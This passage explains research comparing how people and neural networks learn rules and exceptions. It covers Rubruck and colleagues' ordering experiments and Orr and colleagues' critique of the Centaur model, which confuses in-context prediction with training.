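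The networks' learning curves were also similar to people's. People who saw the steady mixture got 44% of the exceptions right in the first block of trials. That is below chance, as we would expect if they were applying the simple rule to the exceptions. However, the researchers had chosen the networks' learning rate, the amount of random noise in their activity and how often they answered at random so that the networks would match people's average accuracy during training. The similarity is therefore partly a result of this tuning.

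The benefit of seeing exceptions later does not depend on the tuning, since it appeared with 34 of the 35 combinations of learning rate and noise that the researchers tried. They also did not tune the networks to match people's strategies directly. The proportions using each strategy differed by an average of 9.1 percentage points between people and networks trained in the same order, compared with about 12.0 points when the researchers shuffled the networks between the three orders. The difference between these averages is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is modest.

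Rubruck and colleagues think the order matters because networks learn to ignore features that seem useless at first. The connections for those features then produce only weak signals and so change slowly, much like the weak connections in the two-layer model of the mice. Exceptions that arrive gradually help the network use those features again.

This explanation predicts that learners already used to simple rules should benefit more from seeing exceptions later. Rubruck and colleagues tested this by giving people a related task first, and the prediction held. This is better evidence than the matching curves because the researchers changed people's prior experience and got the effect they had predicted from the networks.

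### Whether matching curves show the same learning rule

Even a close match between learning curves would not show that people and networks learn by the same rule. Several older models, including some that sort similar objects into groups, also learn simple rules before exceptions. Rubruck and colleagues write that brains do not learn by gradient descent, the method the researchers used to adjust their networks' connections. Their results suggest that people and networks both have difficulty with features they have learned to ignore, but many learning rules could produce that difficulty.

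It also matters which kind of learning researchers are comparing. When Centaur predicts that someone will improve during an experiment, its predictions change because the text it receives gets longer, while its parameters stay fixed. An ordinary language model also works out what "wudsy" means from examples without changing its parameters. Either model can therefore reproduce a person's learning curve without using, at that moment, the learning rule that set its parameters.

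That rule operated earlier, when Llama learned to predict text and Centaur learned from the completed records of thousands of people. Orr and colleagues criticise Binz and colleagues for confusing this learning process with the abilities of the fixed model it produced. People do not learn the task in a psychology experiment by studying thousands of other people's answers. Rubruck's networks are a closer comparison, because they changed after every trial and received the same information as the people. But they started with weak, random connections, while the people already had a lifetime of experience.

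A child develops over years, as their brain grows and they act in the world and learn from other people. Orr and colleagues think it might be possible to relate the stages of a language model's training to a child's early years, but note that Binz and colleagues do not claim to have done so. To test the idea, researchers could give a model experiences like a child's, in a similar order, and save copies of the model during training. They could then compare the copies' errors with those of children at different ages. If the errors matched, researchers could change the order of a few lessons for both the model and the children and see whether the errors still matched.
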